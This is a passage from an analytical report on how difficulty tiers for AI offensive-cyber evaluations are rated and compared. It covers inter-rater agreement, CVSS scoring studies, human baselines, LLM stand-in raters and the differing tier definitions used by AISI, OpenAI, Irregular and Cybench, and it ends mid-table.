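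Longer human times probably account for some of this, but Lyptus also tested models differently. Peters allowed one attempt with at most 25 tool calls on a *Cybench* task, while Lyptus gave models two million tokens. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex reached a time horizon of 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Separating the causes would require running the same models in the same way and calculating their horizons twice, once with each set of human times.

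### Can people solve the tasks at their level?

These comparisons match one measure of a task with another, but a skill tier also implies who can solve the task. Most apprentices should be able to solve an apprentice-level task, and most people with no security training should not. To check this, a tester has to recruit people at several levels and give them all the same tasks. Irregular thinks SOLVE needs extensive testing of this kind.

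AISI commissioned something close to it from RAND, an American research organisation. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues gave hacking challenges to 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026 (*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 2026). The participants were either novices or "technical", and some of the technical group had a cybersecurity background. The challenges formed three attack chains, in which people answered questions as they worked through a complete attack. Half of the participants could use AI tools.

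The trial was meant to measure uplift, which is how much more people achieve with AI than without it. The results from the group without AI are more useful for checking a difficulty label, because the label describes what a person can do alone.

Nearly all participants failed to complete the harder attack chains in eight hours, with or without AI, so these chains must be too difficult for novices and moderately technical people to complete in that time. A practitioner or expert label would fit this result, but choosing between them would require testing both groups to see whether practitioners fail and experts succeed.

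A task that nobody solves may be broken rather than hard. A follow-up study makes this unlikely for these challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, ran the same challenges with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and it solved each one in under an hour, although one model used progress that an earlier model had left on the target. A successful run by an AI agent can confirm that a task works, but it can't confirm that the tier is right because it doesn't show how much skill a person would need.

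On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. The trial's uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant. Even if these two are accurate, they don't help to place the chain in a tier, because they don't include the completion rate without AI. An 18-point increase from 5% to 23% would mean that almost no novice could finish without AI, while one from 60% to 78% would mean that most could. Only the second case would fit a label for non-experts.

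Some participants may also have failed because they gave up. AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. If motivation was part of it, some novices without AI had enough skill to get further than they did. Their failures would make the chain seem to require more skill than it does. The answers to individual questions could help, because they show where in the attack each group stopped.

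The number of participants also limits what such a trial can establish. About 78 participants had no AI. If half were novices and none of them completed a chain, the true completion rate for novices could still be as high as 7%. That's precise enough to conclude that a chain is not novice level, but a group this size is too small to decide close cases. If 20 of 40 people solved a task, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds.

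### Five tasks from an Austrian contest

A much smaller study compares organisers' labels with the results of people who stated their own skill level. Schachner and Wachter (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, mainly followed one student learning to hack with an AI agent. For comparison, they surveyed 29 people who had tried tasks from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. Respondents rated themselves as beginner, intermediate, advanced or expert, and reported which of five tasks they had tried, whether they solved them and how long they spent.

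| Task | Organiser's label | Tried it, of those who answered | Solved it | Mean hours spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | Beginner | 18 of 26 | 16 | 1.78 |
| Cyber-Gateway | Easy | 7 of 16 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Nokia | Easy | 10 of 14 | 10 | 2.29 |
| KDF_Dream | Medium | 4 of 13 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 60-seconds-to-flag | Hard | 4 of 13 | 2 | 7.67 |

The labels match the results fairly well. Nearly everyone who tried the beginner and easy tasks solved them, and people spent longer on the medium and hard ones. But the beginner task took longer on average than one of the easy tasks, and the medium task, KDF_Dream, had a lower solve rate than the hard one. Only four people tried each of those two tasks, so one more solve of KDF_Dream would have removed the difference.

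Respondents who rated themselves higher also tended to be faster. On CorpoFeed, beginners took an average of 3 hours, intermediates 1.7 and experts 0.6. The one advanced player who gave a time took an hour. This suggests that the self-ratings reflect real skill to some extent, even though the survey was anonymous and nobody checked them.

CorpoFeed also allows a direct check of its label, because it's labelled a beginner task and four beginners tried it. Two of them solved it, as did all 14 people who rated themselves higher. The task may be too hard for its label, but two out of four is consistent with a true solve rate among beginners anywhere from 7% to 93%. Average times are no more reliable. The two beginners who tried Nokia spent a mean of 5.1 hours, but the standard deviation implies that one spent about 15 minutes and the other almost ten hours.

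The respondents also chose which tasks to try, and no beginner tried either of the two hardest. Those two tasks would probably have had much lower solve rates if all 29 respondents had tried them. Contestants usually see a task's difficulty label before they open it, so the labels may have put people off. If so, the solve record partly reflects the organiser's labels.

The times can mislead as well. Schachner and Wachter present them as solve times, but their questionnaire asked how long people spent on each task, and some never solved it. Their table of solve rates also lists the only expert who tried KDF_Dream as having solved it. This conflicts with the overall rate of one solve in four, because an intermediate player also solved it. According to the raw answers in the appendix, the expert spent one hour on the task and did not solve it. A tester who relied on the paper's tables would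 record that an expert can solve this medium task in an hour.

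## How far do expert raters agree with one another and with themselves?

Irregular published one SOLVE score for each of its 16 contest tasks, so its comparison with the contest results can't show how much the scores would change if another expert answered the questions. Any tier based on one person's judgement has the same limitation. If two qualified experts often put the same task in different tiers, the tier depends partly on who rated it. A tester can check for this by having two experts rate the same tasks independently, or having one expert rate them again months later, and then measuring how well the ratings match.

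### Measuring agreement

The obvious measure is the share of tasks that get the same tier both times. In this invented example, two raters each sort the same 20 tasks into AISI's four tiers:

| Rater A's tier | B: non-expert | B: apprentice | B: practitioner | B: expert | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Apprentice | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Practitioner | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
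| Expert | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B's total | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 20 |

The raters agree on 12 tasks, or 60%, and differ by one tier on the other eight. But they would agree on some tasks even if they assigned the tiers at random. If each kept the same totals, the chance that both would call a given task "non-expert" is 5/20 × 4/20, or 5%. Adding up the chances for all four tiers gives 25%. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement between two raters, allows for this:

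κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.47

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Plain kappa counts every mismatch equally, so confusing "practitioner" with "expert" is as bad as confusing "non-expert" with "expert". Weighted kappa gives larger mismatches a larger penalty. In the quadratic version, the penalty is the square of the distance, so it is 1 for one tier, 4 for two and 9 for three. The average penalty in the example is 8/20, or 0.4, while random sorting with the same totals would give an average of 2.3:

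κ (quadratic) = 1 − 0.4 / 2.3 ≈ 0.83

With linear penalties of 1, 2 and 3, the result is 0.67. On a common scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" agreement, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (2026) applies this scale to judges sorting requests for malware. Agreement across the same 20 pairs of ratings is therefore moderate, substantial or almost perfect, depending on the penalties.

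All three values are correct. Plain kappa measures how often a second expert would pick exactly the same tier, after allowing for chance. Quadratic kappa mostly measures whether the raters put the tasks in roughly the same order, which they do here. It is more useful to a tester who wants to plot a model's success rate across the whole range of difficulty, because a few one-tier disagreements will barely change the curve.

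One-tier disagreements matter much more when a claim depends on the top tier. Six of the tasks got an "expert" rating from at least one rater, but only three got it from both. Suppose a model solves the two tasks that only rater A put in the top tier and fails the other four. Its success rate on expert tasks is 40% by A's ratings and 0% by B's, a difference that a reader could not infer from a quadratic kappa of 0.83. Such a result is likely, because the two disputed tasks are probably among the easiest in A's top tier.

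The raw percentage can be even more misleading when a tier is small. AISI's reviewers rated only two of the 47 tasks in the 2024 test of o1 as expert level. If another rater had picked two other tasks, that rater and the reviewers would still have agreed that 43 of the 47 were not expert level. Their agreement would be 91%, but kappa would be slightly below zero.

Estimates of agreement are also imprecise when the set of tasks is small. With 20 tasks, an approximate 95% interval for the plain kappa of 0.47 runs from 0.18 to 0.75. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares experts' ranking of security risks in language-model software with a ranking based on recorded incidents. With only 17 risks, weighted kappa is 0.20 and its 90% interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the data can't rule out chance-level agreement.

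### What testers have published

Agreement figures for the difficulty tiers of hacking tasks are hard to find. AISI's procedure for the o1 test couldn't have produced a proper one, because a single researcher adjusted everyone else's proposals instead of rating the tasks independently. Irregular claims that SOLVE's set questions remove the ambiguity over what "easy" and "hard" mean, but concedes in the same article that different experts may score the same vulnerability differently. The company expects more precise definitions to reduce this variation but doesn't report how large it is.

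The nearest figures for hacking tasks come from *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), in which three security experts rated 430 tasks that require a model to demonstrate a known flaw. The experts rated how much work an attacker would still have to do to turn a correct answer into a real attack, rather than how difficult the task was. At level 1 the answer might only crash a program, and at level 4 it already works as an attack. In unclear cases, raters were told to consider who could finish the job, from an expert exploit developer at level 1 to a basic operator at level 4, which closely resembles assigning a skill tier.

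Pairs of experts chose the same level 52.5% of the time. If they used the four levels about as often as the final labels do, they would agree 31% of the time by chance, and plain kappa would also be about 0.31. Saebo and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.615, with a 95% interval of 0.560 to 0.665. Alpha is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters and missing ratings, and the version they used takes the order of the levels into account. Pairs agreed more often, 82.4% of the time, on whether a task belonged in the upper or lower half of the scale.

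These experts averaged over five years' practical experience and had detailed guidelines and a description of each flaw, yet they disagreed on the exact level in almost half of all comparisons. Difficulty ratings might be more consistent, because difficulty is a more familiar idea than remaining work, or less consistent, because difficulty also includes finding the flaw.

Raters agree better when they judge something that has already happened. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) had four people score recordings of AI agents attempting CTF tasks, with two people scoring each recording against a list of milestones, such as gaining a first foothold on the target. Alpha was 0.819 and the average kappa between pairs was 0.78. The scorers only had to check whether the agent had reached each milestone, whereas difficulty raters have to imagine how a person of a certain skill would do.

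### Security professionals and CVSS

The best evidence on whether security experts agree with themselves comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which companies use to decide which flaws to fix first. A rater answers eight questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network and whether the attack requires a user to do something. A formula turns the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five bands from "none" to "critical".

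Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 current CVSS users with an average of 6.5 years' experience using it. They split them into two groups and gave each group written descriptions of four flaws to score. The analysis focused on three questions, out of eight, that experienced users had described as troublesome.

Participants disagreed on all three. One flaw lets an attacker take over the Chrome browser with a malicious image inside a PDF. About 70% answered that the attack comes over the network and 30% that it is local, since the victim's computer opens the file. Another flaw lets an attacker plant code on a web page that runs when somebody visits. The official guidance counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of participants did. The worst question was "scope", which asks whether an attack on one component affects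 others. One participant compared asking ten people about scope to "10 coin tosses". For each of five flaws, about 60% gave one answer and 40% the other.

Wunder and colleagues measured agreement with Finn's coefficient, which compares the variation in the answers with what random answering would produce. It was below 0.1 for every scope question and 0.33 for the Chrome flaw. For a flaw in a banking app, it was 0.75, although the answers were about as divided as those for Chrome, with roughly 60% choosing "network" and nearly 30% "adjacent network". Those two options are one step apart on the scale, while "network" and "local" are two steps apart, so the banking disagreement lowers the coefficient less. Quadratic kappa also gives little weight to disagreements of one tier.

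Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of their original flaws, along with two new ones that served as distractors. Of these participants, 68% put at least one original flaw in a different severity band from before. Each person had two chances to change, so the share of individual ratings that changed was lower, at 51 of 118, or 43%. Of those 51 ratings, 27 moved up and 24 moved down, so the participants hadn't generally become stricter or more lenient, and most of the change looks like noise.

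Years of experience with CVSS had no measurable effect on how many questions participants answered correctly. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them.

### Does this apply to difficulty ratings?

Like CVSS, SOLVE turns a specialist's answers to set questions into a score from 0 to 10. Irregular modelled SOLVE's bands on those of CVSS, with the same boundaries at 4, 7 and 9. The CVSS results show that this format doesn't guarantee agreement, even among people who use CVSS every week.

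The percentages probably don't carry over to SOLVE. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose contentious questions, so a typical CVSS question would presumably produce less disagreement. Their participants also worked from descriptions a few sentences long, and the median CVSS user spends five minutes on a flaw at work. A SOLVE evaluator, by contrast, has studied the task and knows the solution, which should remove disagreements caused by missing information.

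Difficulty is harder to rate than CVSS severity for other reasons too. Raters can settle many CVSS disputes by looking up the official answer in a manual with 29 worked examples. Whether a newcomer could find a particular flaw depends on what newcomers know, which no manual can settle. SOLVE evaluators also have to judge degrees of complexity, while most of the disputed CVSS answers were choices between two or three categories.

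The changes over time are the most worrying result for difficulty ratings. Participants read the same descriptions both times, so new information about the flaws can't easily explain why 43% of the ratings changed. People who don't reproduce their own ratings can't reliably match anyone else's. Testers of hacking tasks could run the same check with little extra work, since an expert who has already studied a task needs much less time to rate it again. But the expert might remember the earlier rating, which would make the ratings look more consistent than they are.

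### Fourteen hours or twenty

AISI's estimates for The Last Ones, one of its own tests, show how much expert judgements of time can vary. In this cyber range, an agent takes over a simulated company network in 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, estimates that this would take a human expert 14 hours. AISI's April 2026 post on Claude Mythos Preview also describes the range as having 32 steps, but estimates 20 hours. The post refers readers to the paper for details and does not explain the higher figure.

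The two estimates may differ because AISI changed the range, timed somebody on part of it or asked different experts. They may also describe different people, since the paper refers to "a human expert" and the post only to "humans". When the American standards agency NIST later used the range to test the model Kimi K3, it reported roughly 20 hours for a human expert, without mentioning that this was an estimate or that a lower one existed.

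The higher estimate is 43% above the lower one. That difference is modest for a guess about such a long task, but it affects how impressive a result sounds. According to the paper, the best run at the time completed 22 of the 32 steps, which corresponded to about 6 of the 14 hours. If every step takes proportionally longer under the new estimate, the same run would correspond to about 8.6 hours. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, models would need almost two and a half months to make as much progress as the change of estimate alone would suggest.

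### Making ratings more reliable

A tester can first measure how closely experts agree by having two of them rate the same tasks without seeing each other's ratings or any contest results. Having a colleague check the scores, as Irregular does for its scenarios, helps catch mistakes, but a colleague who has seen a task scored 6 is less likely to give it a 3. Solve records can influence raters in the same way. Peters planned to reconcile a paid expert's time estimates with first solve times, which is reasonable as long as the expert commits to the estimates before seeing the solve times and the researchers keep both sets.

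Blind rating is expensive because a second rater has to learn each task from scratch, whereas the author already knows it. A tester can save money by double-rating only a random sample, but the sample can't be very small. Even with 100 tasks instead of 20, the interval around a kappa of 0.47 would run from about 0.34 to 0.60. If the main claim concerns the top tier, it makes sense to double-rate every task near that tier's lower boundary and only a sample of the rest.

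Anchor tasks correct for raters who are consistently too strict or too lenient. They have good solve records, and the tester gives them to every rater as reference points for each tier. The tester can also hide a few such tasks among the new ones. If a rater places most of the hidden tasks a tier too high, that rater's other ratings probably need lowering. Printing the anchors on the rating form would be better than putting them in a manual, because few CVSS users read the CVSS manual.

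AISI could use the tasks on which it has timed experts as anchors, but few of these tasks are at the top of the scale, where raters need anchors most. Adding an anchor there means paying several people to attempt a task that takes a day or more.

Anchors don't remove random errors, but averaging several raters does reduce them. Suppose each rating is the sum of the task's true difficulty and a random error, and call the variance of the true difficulties T and that of the errors E. The reliability of one rater, r, is the share of the variation that reflects real differences between tasks, T / (T + E). It also equals the correlation to expect between two such raters. Averaging k raters divides the error variance by k, so the reliability of the average is T / (T + E/k). Written in terms of r, this is the Spearman-Brown formula:

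R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If one rater has a reliability of 0.5, three raters together reach 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. The gains shrink after that:

| Number of raters | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 9 | 0.90 |

For *CyberDualEval*, Saebo and colleagues combined their three experts' ratings by majority vote, and used the rounded average when all three differed. If their alpha of 0.615 is roughly the reliability of one expert, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of three experts' combined ratings at about 0.83. An experiment indicates that the combined labels reflected a real difference, even though pairs of experts disagreed on nearly half of the individual ratings. The researchers gave AI models working demonstrations of flaws and asked them to build full attacks. One DeepSeek model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with a level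 4 demonstration and on 15 without it. A level 3 demonstration raised its successes only from 14 to 17 out of 24.

Averaging several experts' ratings costs less than timing people, at least for long tasks. If an expert needs two hours to study and rate a task, three experts would need 282 hours to rate 47 tasks. That would cost about $40,500 at the hourly rate METR uses for software engineers. About the same amount would pay for three successful timed runs on each of six eight-hour tasks at that rate, if half of all attempts fail.

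The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent, but some aren't. If all three raters overlook the same shortcut, averaging will only make the wrong rating look more certain. Combining ratings also tends to shrink the top tier. If each rater calls five tasks "expert" but they choose partly different ones, fewer than five may get that rating from a majority. A tester should publish the individual ratings along with the combined tier, so that readers can see which tasks in the expert tier only some raters placed there.

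### Language models as stand-in experts

Because experts are expensive, researchers have tried replacing expert panels with language models. These attempts usually imitate the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates independently, see an anonymous summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their estimates. According to *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026), a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. The paper's version runs in minutes, with a language model playing all the experts, each with a different invented background.

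Lorenz and Fritz tested panels of five simulated experts on three hacking benchmarks, including *Cybench*. They hid one AI agent's success rate, showed the panel the other agents' results and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. The correlation between estimated and true rates ranged from 0.87 to 0.95.

That is a strong result, but for *Cybench* the panels estimated an agent's overall score across all 40 tasks, not how hard each task was. When the researchers removed the names and descriptions of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation fell to around zero or below. When they put this information back, the descriptions of the agents accounted for most of the improvement. The panels were mainly judging how good each agent was, which they could do well without being able to tell an apprentice task from an expert one.

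In one comparison of risk estimates, Lorenz and Fritz's simulated panel differed from a human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, while two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. This result partly reflects how little human panels agree. If all the comparisons covered the same quantities, the simulated panel must also have differed from the other human panel by at least 11.6 points.

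In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how much attackers would gain from AI that could solve particular benchmark tasks. The experts estimated twice, with a discussion in between, and their estimates varied more as the tasks became harder. Simulated experts gave probabilities similar to the humans' but often much lower estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers. Their estimates of total risk also fell further below the humans' as the tasks became harder, yet they expressed less uncertainty than the humans. If they behaved the same way when rating difficulty, they would look most certain in the top tier, where human experts may agree least.

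Adding more simulated experts might not help, because characters played by one model are likely to share its mistakes. Lorenz and Fritz varied the characters' backgrounds so that their estimates wouldn't be too alike. They also found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic made similar predictions, and took this as a sign that the predictions reflected the tasks. But the two models may have learned the same errors from similar training data, in which case the Spearman-Brown formula would overstate the benefit of a larger panel.

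For now, a model's rating is best used to choose which tasks a second human should rate. If a model and the task's author disagree by two tiers, an expert should review the rating. To justify replacing human raters with models, a tester would have to give the models unpublished tasks, hide the measured human times, and show that the models' ratings predict those times at least as well as a second expert's ratings.

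## Why can the same tier name mean different things at different testers?

Even when raters agree perfectly on one tester's scale, another tester may use the same tier name for different people, different tasks or a different way of counting successes. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (December 2024) reported that o1 solved 13% of professional tasks in 12 attempts. The same month, US AISI and UK AISI tested nearly the same model and reported that it solved 45% of *Cybench*, whose tasks come from "professional-level" contests, in ten attempts.

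### One model, 13% and 45%

Two other OpenAI models allow the same comparison:

| Model | OpenAI's professional tasks | *Cybench*, tested by the US institute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% in 10 attempts | 27.5% in 10 attempts |
| o1-preview | 16% in 12 attempts | 35% in 10 attempts |
| o1 | 13% in 12 attempts | 45% in 10 attempts |

*Cybench* was easier for all three models, but by very different amounts, so no fixed factor converts one "professional" score into the other. The two testers also ranked o1 and o1-preview in opposite orders. OpenAI attributes o1-preview's lead on OpenAI's tasks largely to better instruction-following.

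The number of attempts can't explain the gap for o1. OpenAI allowed two more attempts, which should have raised its figure. With one attempt per task, o1 solved 34.5% of *Cybench* on average.

The model version probably explains little of the gap in scores. OpenAI tested a near-final version, while the two institutes tested an early one with faults in tool calling and output formatting, which should have lowered their score. The early version also lacked some of the planned safety measures, so it may have refused less often. Versions can still matter, as OpenAI's September 2024 *o1 system card* for o1-preview and o1-mini shows. On professional tasks, a near-final o1-preview scored 2.5% and the final version 7.3%, which is almost three times as high but only about five percentage points more.

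Agent setup could explain more of the difference. OpenAI stopped each attempt after 60 rounds of tool use, while the US institute allowed 100 messages with one tool call each. o1 solved more tasks as the number of messages grew. The two institutes also adjusted their agents to help o1 recover from formatting errors. METR had similar trouble when it tested o1 for OpenAI on other tasks. Even after adapting its scaffold, METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. If OpenAI's own scaffold had the same problem, its 13% was too low.

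OpenAI's results for o1-preview show how much a tester's changes to its method can affect scores within a tier. Between September and December, the model's score rose from 7.3% to 16% on professional tasks and from 0% to 25% on collegiate tasks. OpenAI calls the differences slight and attributes them to an updated evaluation methodology. The system cards from both months describe 12 attempts, 60 rounds and the same rules for choosing tasks, so a reader can't tell what changed.

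Task selection could account for the whole gap. OpenAI was already requiring at least two chained exploitation steps in 2024, a rule that would exclude many of the easiest *Cybench* tasks. The US institute's results for each task show how much such a choice matters:

| *Cybench* tasks counted | Solved by o1 in ten attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 | 18 | 45% |
| Without the 4 forensics tasks, a category OpenAI didn't use | 15 of 36 | 42% |
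| Only those with a first solve time over 11 minutes | 7 of 29 | 24% |
| Only those with a first solve time over an hour | 2 of 19 | 11% |

A tester who used the US institute's agent and fewer attempts than OpenAI, but kept only the 19 slowest tasks, would have reported about the same score as OpenAI. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's tasks were that hard, because a weaker agent could also have scored that low on easier tasks. Running o1 on *Cybench* with OpenAI's scaffold would have separated the effect of the tasks from the effect of the agent.

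The British institute tested o1 for the same report and, according to its summary, o1 scored 46% on "apprentice" tasks. On the British scale at that time, an apprentice was someone with one to three years of professional experience, so the tier also described professionals. A reader who compared only the tier names would miss this and conclude that o1 was as good at professional work as at apprentice work.

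### AISI redefines its apprentice and its expert

A year later, AISI used "apprentice" differently. Its December 2025 trends report describes apprentice-level tasks as needing less than a year of experience, but elsewhere refers to tasks "requiring one year of cyber expertise", apparently meaning the same tier.

A person with two years in the job counted as an apprentice under the 2024 definition but has too much experience for the 2025 one. That person would presumably now be a practitioner, though the trends report gives no range of years for that tier. If the practitioner tier now covers everything between apprentice and expert, it starts at one year of experience instead of three and runs to ten.

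The definition of an expert also changed. In 2024, an expert was a veteran with deep knowledge of different fields of security, with no minimum number of years. In 2025, an expert-level task was one that typically requires more than ten years of experience. Someone who has spent 12 years only on cryptography meets the 2025 definition but arguably not the 2024 one. The government's press notice, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, uses the phrase "up to 10 years", which is the upper limit for a practitioner on the 2024 scale.

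These changes matter most for claims about progress. AISI reports that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50% in 2025. If the tasks kept their labels and AISI only reworded the definition, the rise is real, but it applies to tasks that AISI's reviewers once thought needed one to three years of experience. If AISI re-sorted the tasks, the rise is real as long as it also recalculated the old scores for the new groups. AISI doesn't say in its trends report which of these happened.

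AISI also assigns difficulty levels to the individual flags in a cyber range, but there it bases them on complexity. A flag could therefore get a high level because reaching it takes many actions, even if none of them requires much experience.

### The names side by side

The next table compares the most common names. The RAND entry refers to the trial by Aguirre and colleagues.

| Name | Who uses it | Method | Reference population | Definition |
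|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | RAND | Sorts people, not tasks | Participants in the trial | The less skilled of two groups; the other is "technical" |
| Novice or technical non-expert | AISI | Expert rating | Technical people outside security, such as software engineers | Little or no security knowledge |
| Apprentice | AISI, 2024 | Expert rating in each field of skill | Security staff | 1–3 years of professional experience |
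| Apprentice | AISI, 2025 | Expert rating | Newcomers to security | Under 1 year of experience |
| Practitioner | AISI, 2024 | Expert rating in each field of skill | Security staff | 3–10 years of professional experience |
| Professional | OpenAI | Rating by an in-house expert | Security professionals, with no years given | Needs professional-level knowledge and skills, and at least two chained steps |
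| Professional | *Cybench* | Competition level | Entrants in four contests | Comes from a contest classed as professional |
| Hard | SOLVE | Score from set questions | Security researchers | 7.0–8.9; an expert researcher can solve it |
| Expert | SOLVE | Score from set questions | Security researchers | 9.0–10.0; usually needs top skills |
| Expert | AISI, 2024 | Expert rating in each field of skill | Security staff | A veteran with deep knowledge of different fields |
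| Expert | AISI, 2025 | Expert rating | Security staff | Typically over 10 years of experience |

The tier name "expert" is the easiest to misread. In SOLVE, Irregular's scale, an expert security researcher can solve tasks in the hard band, and the expert band is for tasks above that level. AISI's expert tier contains tasks that require an expert, so judging by the definitions alone, it is closer to SOLVE's hard band than to its expert band. A reader who matched the tiers by name would therefore compare a model's results on tasks of different difficulty.

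The lower tiers are also based on people with different experience. SOLVE's easy tasks suit a newcomer to security research, which means finding flaws in software and writing exploits. That newcomer may already have spent five years defending a company's network, which would make them a practitioner on AISI's 2024 scale. A task could therefore be easy for SOLVE's newcomer but too hard for an AISI apprentice.

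RAND's labels, such as "novice", describe the people in its trial, who were all given the same challenges. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that AI agents put offensive hacking within reach of novices, meaning the people using the agents. The attacks may be well above novice level, since the participants almost never completed the harder ones. AISI's lowest tier instead describes tasks that are supposed to be easy enough for a novice.

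### Combining several demands into one name

Testers can also agree on the difficulty of every step in a task and still put the whole task in different tiers. Suppose a task has five steps, all rated as doable by a beginner with some training. A tester who uses the highest step rating puts the task in that same tier, as does a tester who averages the ratings.

Irregular's formula for longer attacks gives a higher rating. If each step scores 3.0, which is in the easy band, the combined score is

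ln(5e³ − 4) ≈ 4.6

before any points for planning, which makes the task medium. OpenAI's rule counts steps in a third way. The task has more than two, so it could qualify as collegiate or professional, and the in-house expert would decide which. A timed baseline adds up the time for all five steps, so a tester who sorts tasks by working time might put it in the top tier.

The highest rating is better for judging whether a model can replace a scarce specialist. Adding up the steps is more informative about whether it can keep going without a person to correct it, because an agent with a 90% chance of completing each of five independent steps completes all five only 59% of the time. If two testers use different rules and report only the tier, their results for "apprentice" tasks measure different abilities.

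### What the solver is told

A tier name applies to a task with a specific set of instructions. AISI shortened the instructions for some of its CSAW tasks. Other testers who use tasks from that contest may keep the original wording, so some of their "university" tasks may be easier versions of AISI's.

*Cybench* comes with optional subtasks. For the website with the leaked password, these lead the agent through finding the password, finding the insecure code, writing the exploit and retrieving the secret. An agent given the subtasks knows what to look for and in what order. The task is labelled "professional" either way, because the label comes from the contest.

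CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications, has two versions. In one, the model gets a description of the flaw, and in the other it gets only a general account of the task. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on the version without the description and also withheld the applications' source code. The system card, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, reports that in-house experts consider these flaws relatively straightforward. They may be straightforward for someone who can read the code. A tester who supplied both the code and the description would be giving a much easier test under the same name.

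Tools can have a similar effect. The US institute gave its agents commands for Ghidra, a program that turns compiled software into nearly readable code. An agent that must first install and learn such a program may run out of messages on a reverse-engineering task it could otherwise solve. Raters should therefore state which tools they assumed the solver would have.

### From 73% to 68.6%

The same model can also get different scores from the same tester on a tier with the same name. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level tasks 73% of the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that in AISI's later comparison of the two models, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%. The article gives no reason for Mythos Preview's drop from 73%.

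The published numbers do give some clues. For GPT-5.5, the system card reports that it solved 90.5% of AISI's expert tasks at least once in five attempts, with a margin of 12.9 points, and that GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, with a margin of 19.8. These are 19 and 15 out of 21 tasks, and the margins are what AISI's usual formula gives for a 95% interval with 21 tasks. Five attempts at each of 21 tasks make 105 attempts, and all the expert scores in the later comparison fit that total:

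| Model | Expert-tier score | Successes out of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 75 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 72 |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% | 51 |

If the tier also had 21 tasks then, the earlier 73% would be 77 successes in 105 attempts. The whole drop would be five fewer successes, and AISI makes five attempts at each task.

A new version of the model is an unlikely explanation. AISI received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview but found that it did better on cyber tests than the first one. The GPT-5.5 comparison also seems to use the older checkpoint, because it lists three complete solutions in ten attempts at the simulated network The Last Ones, while the newer checkpoint had six.

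Chance could explain the drop if AISI ran the tests again. With 105 attempts and a success rate of about 70%, the standard error of the difference between two sets of runs is at most about 6 points, which is more than the drop. GPT-5.5's score rose by a similar amount, from 66.7% in OpenAI's card to 71.4% in AISI's comparison. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% in both, which suggests that the tasks stayed the same, so GPT-5.5's rise probably came from new runs or a different checkpoint.

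AISI may still have changed its tasks after the April post. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* attributes the later scores to an "advanced suite", a name AISI didn't use in April. AISI could have repaired a faulty task, replaced some or moved a few between tiers. New runs seem at least as likely as changed tasks, but only AISI can confirm what happened.

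The difference is small, but it is larger than the 2.8 points between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the later comparison. Using Mythos Preview's score from the April post and GPT-5.5's from the later one would reverse their order in that comparison, though neither lead is large enough to mean much.

AISI's expert tier grew from two tasks in 2024 to apparently 21 out of 95 in 2026, so a reader could infer very little from a 2024 "expert-level" score about how a model would do on the later set.

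Testers can count different numbers of tasks even in a fixed public benchmark. Murray and colleagues list 42 *Cybench* tasks instead of the usual 40. They started from a score of 55% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 37 tasks, or about 20 solved, and counted the other five as failures, which lowered the score to 48%. Out of 40 tasks, 20 solves would be 50%. In part of their analysis, they also group the tasks under labels such as "easy" and "medium", so a task can be "professional" in *Cybench* and "easy" in their study.

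### What testers would have to publish

To compare its tiers with another tester's, a tester would have to publish more than definitions:

| Information | What it would settle | Would it reveal private tasks? |
|---|---|---|
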